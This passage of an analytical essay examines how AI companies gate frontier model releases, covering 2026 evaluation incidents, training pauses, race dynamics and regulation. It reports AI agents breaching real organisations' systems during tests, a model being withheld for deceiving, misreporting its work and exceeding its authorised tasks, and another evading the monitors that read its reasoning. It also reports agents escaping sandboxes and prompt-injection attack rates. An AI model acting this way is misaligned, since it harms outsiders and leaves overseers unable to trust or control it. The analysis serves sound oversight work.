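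The test's difficulty also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Evaluators need very hard tasks so that good models don't reach the maximum score, but agents seem more likely to break the rules when a task is nearly impossible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was.

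Weeks earlier, METR had listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models as one reason for reassurance. That monitoring didn't cover the cyber tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour.

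After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated to April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July, and the two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

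Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the test environment. Each incident involved a different model:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but didn't stop.
- Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
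- An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions about the models from three incidents. Still, in the Mythos 5 case the model wrongly thought it was in a test, and the same mistake would make Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulation dangerous. Companies worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but it may also behave worse when it mistakes a real situation for one.

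AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, some aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they don't give a good estimate of how often such behaviour occurs. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, though, the agent failed only because a person refused to accept its malicious code.

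AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It acknowledges that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It also can't yet say when the agents thought they were in a test.

These incidents weaken the case for fast release because each test can do harm, and more releases mean more tests. Better predictions can't solve this problem. At Anthropic's rate of one breach per 23,500 tests, a company that ran 20,000 such tests for every release would expect nearly one breach per release until it fixed the cause.

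### Acting before the evidence is complete

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model is dangerous, it treats the model as dangerous. This is the quickest way to handle uncertain evidence, because a company that does it doesn't need an exact time horizon or the results of a biology trial. OpenAI did this with Astra, strengthening its controls once it decided the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability.

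The company then depends on its safeguards, which also need testing. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 attacks that tried to hijack an agent with instructions hidden in material it was reading. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% against Sol. This is a big improvement, but real attackers can try more than 15 times.

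Treating a model as dangerous takes much more time when the safeguards it needs don't exist yet than when the company can reuse old ones. It can also inconvenience honest users, such as security researchers whose requests look suspicious.

A wide safety margin also saves time. Once a company has assessed one model thoroughly and shown that it is far from dangerous, it only has to check that later models haven't used up the margin. METR took this approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models surviving and copying themselves outside human control, so it checked that the new model was only an incremental improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which was more capable or about equal overall and had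 been judged by Anthropic to pose very low alignment risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours and that horizons double every four months. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been about 11 months from that threshold even at the top of its estimated range, 350 minutes. Sol would have had no margin, because the top of its range was 40 hours by METR's usual scoring, although the best estimate was only 11.3 hours. A company therefore needs a wider margin when its tests are less precise, but the margin shrinks as models improve. A gate is most trustworthy for models that are clearly far below a threshold, so a company can most safely speed up those releases.

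### Better tests and safer places to run them

More realistic tests can reduce evaluation awareness, but designing them takes work. OpenAI wrote some of its alignment evaluations after Astra had finished training, so that the model couldn't have learned to pass them. In one, a model doing office work meets a restriction, such as a message denying it access. Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Writing tests after training takes time when a company is most eager to release. The company can reuse them on the next model, but it has to keep them out of training and will eventually need new ones.

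Realism can also conflict with containment. Real internet access makes a cyber test more like actual use, but it also lets an agent harm outsiders. When AISI tested Astra, it used other language models to simulate the outside world. This protected outsiders, but Astra sometimes noticed that something was wrong. A company may have to test its most capable models less realistically and compensate with a wider margin.

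Better containment slows a company down mainly when the company first builds it. OpenAI has been isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and monitoring agents while they work. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", including a pause in some training. AISI is also adding finer internet access controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

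Once a company has built contained environments, each test should take only slightly longer, apart from interruptions by false alarms. The company can then release models often, but it has to slow down while it builds the environments. Otherwise, it will be testing its most capable models in environments it already knows are inadequate.

### Gates before training and internal use

A model can do harm before release, so a company also needs a gate before internal use. OpenAI now requires alignment evaluations before its staff can use an Astra model, and a failure can block that use. Access is then restricted for a period before the model becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

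This delays staff who want to work with the model. It should delay the public release by less, because the company would have to run many of the same tests eventually. Restricted internal use can also reveal problems in long tasks that short tests miss, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model.

A model changes as it trains, so a single test isn't enough. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment. A test early in the run would have found less of this than one near the end. The company has to repeat the tests or monitor the whole run, which mostly takes computing power if nothing goes wrong.

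A gate before training has to assess a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI has used smaller training runs to check behaviour and safeguards before going ahead with its largest one. The large run has to wait for the small ones to finish, so a company can't avoid the delay by running more tests at once. The small runs may also miss an ability that appears only in the larger model.

Even then, somebody has to run the first capability test without knowing what the model can do, so the company has to contain the model during that test as though it were dangerous. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could do.

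## What happens when a gate would delay a release?

A gate protects users only if the company obeys it even when that delays a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite doubts from some of its testers. The company's record in 2026 is better, though mixed. It held back one new model completely, released another with some abilities restricted, and twice stopped part of its training. Anthropic also paused some of its work, and was forced to withdraw its best public model for 19 days.

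### The stopped and restricted releases of 2026

US export controls, not Anthropic's own gate, took Claude Fable 5 offline on 12 June, three days after its launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the company objected that nobody had shown it a broad way around the safeguards. Anthropic still trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens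 requests and answers), which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding work than before. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The episode shows that a government can stop a model at short notice, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic obeys its own tests.

GPT-6 Astra is a better test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

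By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

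OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It then judged the protections sufficient and began releasing the model on 3 September, but allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cyber work.

So OpenAI obeyed the gate, but it set the criteria for passing while the model was waiting. When it wrote the framework in 2025, it hadn't specified which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and had only promised to halt further development until it did. A company in that position has a strong reason to choose safeguards it can finish soon.

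The strongest evidence that companies obey their gates is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In May 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but sixteen months later it withheld its most advanced model over similar concerns.

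OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after that decision. The model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 back partly because of how it reported its work. The new model may report its work much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6. Without GPT-6.1's scores and a stated pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

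### Pauses in training

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research and work on customers' products continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The September pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was shorter but stricter. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly by using previously unknown software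 flaws. OpenAI reported that it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses before resuming training.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, mentions that OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before the cancellation, while the training pause was in force. The pause didn't prevent these launches because the models were already trained. This means an 11-day pause in training can do a company very little harm in the market.

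*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* raises the related objection that short pauses won't mean much if OpenAI can do most of the training for a new generation within a week. That is right if the purpose is to slow AI progress, but a pause to repair a training environment has to last only as long as the repair.

Anthropic also paused some work. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that, to strengthen safety, Anthropic has since delayed a stage of pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data.

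By late November 2026, the main cases stood as follows:

| Case | Who or what stopped it | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US export controls | 19 days offline | Back since 1 July; Anthropic has released two successors |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | Several weeks, for parts of the work | Released in September with cyber functions restricted |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Large run restarted on 28 August |
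| OpenAI's September pause | A model's internet access | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | Not released | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

### Releasing part of a model

In most of these cases, the company made a partial release. A company can do this by limiting a model to some users or turning some functions off. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable cyber configurations for vetted users. The versions ordinary businesses can buy are therefore deliberately somewhat less capable than the companies know their models to be.

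A restricted release reduces the conflict between speed and safety. Most of Astra's customers wanted help with code, documents or research, and they got the model within a month of the first warning. Only security specialists had to wait longer. Restricting a release also makes it easier for a company to obey its gate, because the company can still earn money from the model's other uses.

Releasing a model with safeguards instead of delaying it gets it to users sooner but can interrupt their work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because every step could be wrongly stopped. If a monitor wrongly stops one harmless step in 1,000, it will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks that take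 200 steps. Monitoring also uses computing power, and OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test on flaws in V8 and Chrome disclosed between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then tightened the default limits further, so much that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work.

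The safety of a restricted release also depends on how well its restrictions work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in 12, and other safeguards had to catch those.

Some faults can't be blocked separately from the rest of a model. Cyber help is a fairly distinct function, so a company can block it and release the rest. But GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its instructions could appear in any long task. OpenAI could perhaps have released it only for short conversations, or made it ask permission for every action, but this would have removed much of the reason to use a model designed to work with less human help. Restricted release helps least when the fault lies in a model's general behavior, so that is when a company most needs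 to be willing to wait.

### The pressure to override

The companies have strong commercial reasons not to wait. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report growing alarm among staff at both companies. Some worry that managers will put commercial interests first, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The companies are reportedly discussing whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or open them only for particular purposes, and some researchers want to stop training new ones. Neither company has announced such a decision.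 These fears are anonymous and concern future choices, so they aren't evidence that anyone has overridden a gate. Anthropic told Axios that it would delay releases when necessary, even at a loss.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out a well-known model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams are trying to build a powerful AI before the others do:

1. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1.
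2. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

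Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore has no reason to cut its precautions further as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.4 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth nearly 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.2 from letting the leader win.

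| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |

Both teams would prefer a safe win by the leader to a likely disaster, but more caution would risk letting the rival win unless the leader were further ahead or the rival cared less about losing.

In the model, knowing the teams' capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because a close race leads both to cut their precautions. With five teams, it rises from 80% without this information to 83% with it. AI companies publish benchmark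 scores with every launch, so they know fairly well how close they are.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, while AI companies release many models and can recover from losing a lead. A bad release also hurts the company that made it, through lost customers and lawsuits, before it hurts rivals.

The model does show how a faster gate could reduce risk. If each unit of safety slows a team by k instead of 1, the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(ke), so halving the time precautions take doubles the leader's safety level. In the example above, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. This is a good argument for investing in quick tests, but it doesn't apply to slow precautions such as laboratory trials, which a company in a close race will be tempted to skip.

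### Clauses about rivals

Companies' safety policies openly account for competitive pressure. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

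Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause. If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because it would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In the February 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

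The companies reason that strict safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can use another. This can be true for each company separately, but the result can still be bad for all of them if they all act on it. Suppose an attacker can try five companies' models. One company's safeguards fail against the attack 10% of the time, and the other four companies' fail 1% of the time. If failures are independent, the attacker succeeds against at least one model about 14% of the time. If one of the four relaxes its safeguards to a 9% failure rate, this rises to 21%. If all four do, it rises to 38%, even though each one's safeguards still fail less often than the first company's.

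Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it loosened its promise to pause development if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under version 3.0 of its policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't have helped anyone if Anthropic had stopped by itself. Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

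This closely matches the race model, in which a leader with a small advantage can't take many safety precautions without losing its lead. Anthropic may also have been more honest than a company that keeps a promise in writing and breaks it under pressure. But the condition makes the pledge weakest when competition is closest. Each company judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and because the lead on Epoch AI's index has typically changed hands about every seven weeks, a company could often conclude that it doesn't.

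Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold sets off an alarm at a definite point, even if that point is slightly too high or too low.

Anthropic has since been more cautious than this condition alone would suggest. It paused risky training in August and delayed pre-training in the autumn while competing closely with OpenAI. These decisions count in its favour, but customers and governments can't rely on a company to repeat a voluntary decision when the next delay would hurt it more.

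### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

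The act makes a company's own gate legally binding but doesn't set a pass mark, and the company can rewrite the gate if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to make a company worth over a trillion dollars delay a launch. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits may matter more.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban. It follows California's approach of making companies disclose what they did, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

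The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) deals most directly with frequent releases. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A signatory has to complete a full assessment of severe risks before it puts a covered model on the market. If a later change to the model undermines the conclusion that those risks were acceptable, the signatory has to update the assessment before releasing the change. It also generally has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months.

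The code lets a developer skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already fully assessed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of dangerous capabilities and have safeguards that are at least as good, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. Comparing new models with a fully assessed one prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed, as Anthropic's old policy did. But the exemption depends on quick tests, so a model that deliberately underperformed on them could also avoid the outside evaluation that might have exposed it.

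The AI Act has stronger penalties than the American laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The US government also stopped a model, Fable 5, but it used an export order that took effect immediately. Anthropic has since offered designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that such disputes can happen before a launch.

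### Evaluators inside the company

Laws that require a company to report its tests don't let anyone else repeat those tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could make releases both faster and safer. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't enough time to interpret the model's good behaviour. An evaluator who worked with the model throughout its training could design tests well before launch and also examine training and internal use, which no release gate covers.

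The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives an idea of what such access can reveal. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. An agreement on embedded evaluators should therefore include a right to retest.

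The company should also decide what happens when outside evaluators object to a release. If they can only advise, the company can overrule them as OpenAI overruled the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update, although outside evaluators don't depend on the company for their careers. If they can publish their objection before the release, overruling them becomes harder. Letting them block the release would protect users most, but they would need a clear standard for doing so. Otherwise, the decision would depend on their discretion instead of the company's.

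On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company can still override its gate.

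### Approving the test in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to let companies update a product often without reviewing every update. Makers of medical devices normally need a new review before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits AI software badly, since its makers may want to retrain it on new data every few months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts:

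- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the performance each new version must reach, and how users will receive it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together

If a new version is within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without another submission. Otherwise, the maker can't use the plan to release it.

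The FDA has illustrated the idea with software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. A version that does this can go straight to hospitals. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, that may be a valuable improvement, but the maker needs a new review before claiming it because the plan didn't mention it.

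The FDA's arrangement is the argument for fast release with an outside body in charge of the gate. The agency agrees to the test before anyone knows whether the next version will pass, so the maker can't lower the pass mark to meet a launch date. The slow work happens once, and later updates take only as long as the tests. The arrangement also separates improvements to existing functions from new abilities, for which offline tests are least reliable.

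An AI regulator could approve a similar plan for retraining a chatbot or adjusting a coding agent. The plan might set maximum scores for dangerous capabilities, a fixed limit on flattery, and a minimum share of attacks that the safeguards must stop. It would also have to require new test questions for each version.

Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a medical device. The intensive-care software has one use, and its maker can check its warnings against what happened to the patients, whereas a chatbot has millions of uses and people will discover more after its release. The regulator would have to limit the plan to particular dangers and demand a full review of any model that scored well above its predecessor. Companies whose flagship models gain new abilities every few months would save time mostly on the updates in between.
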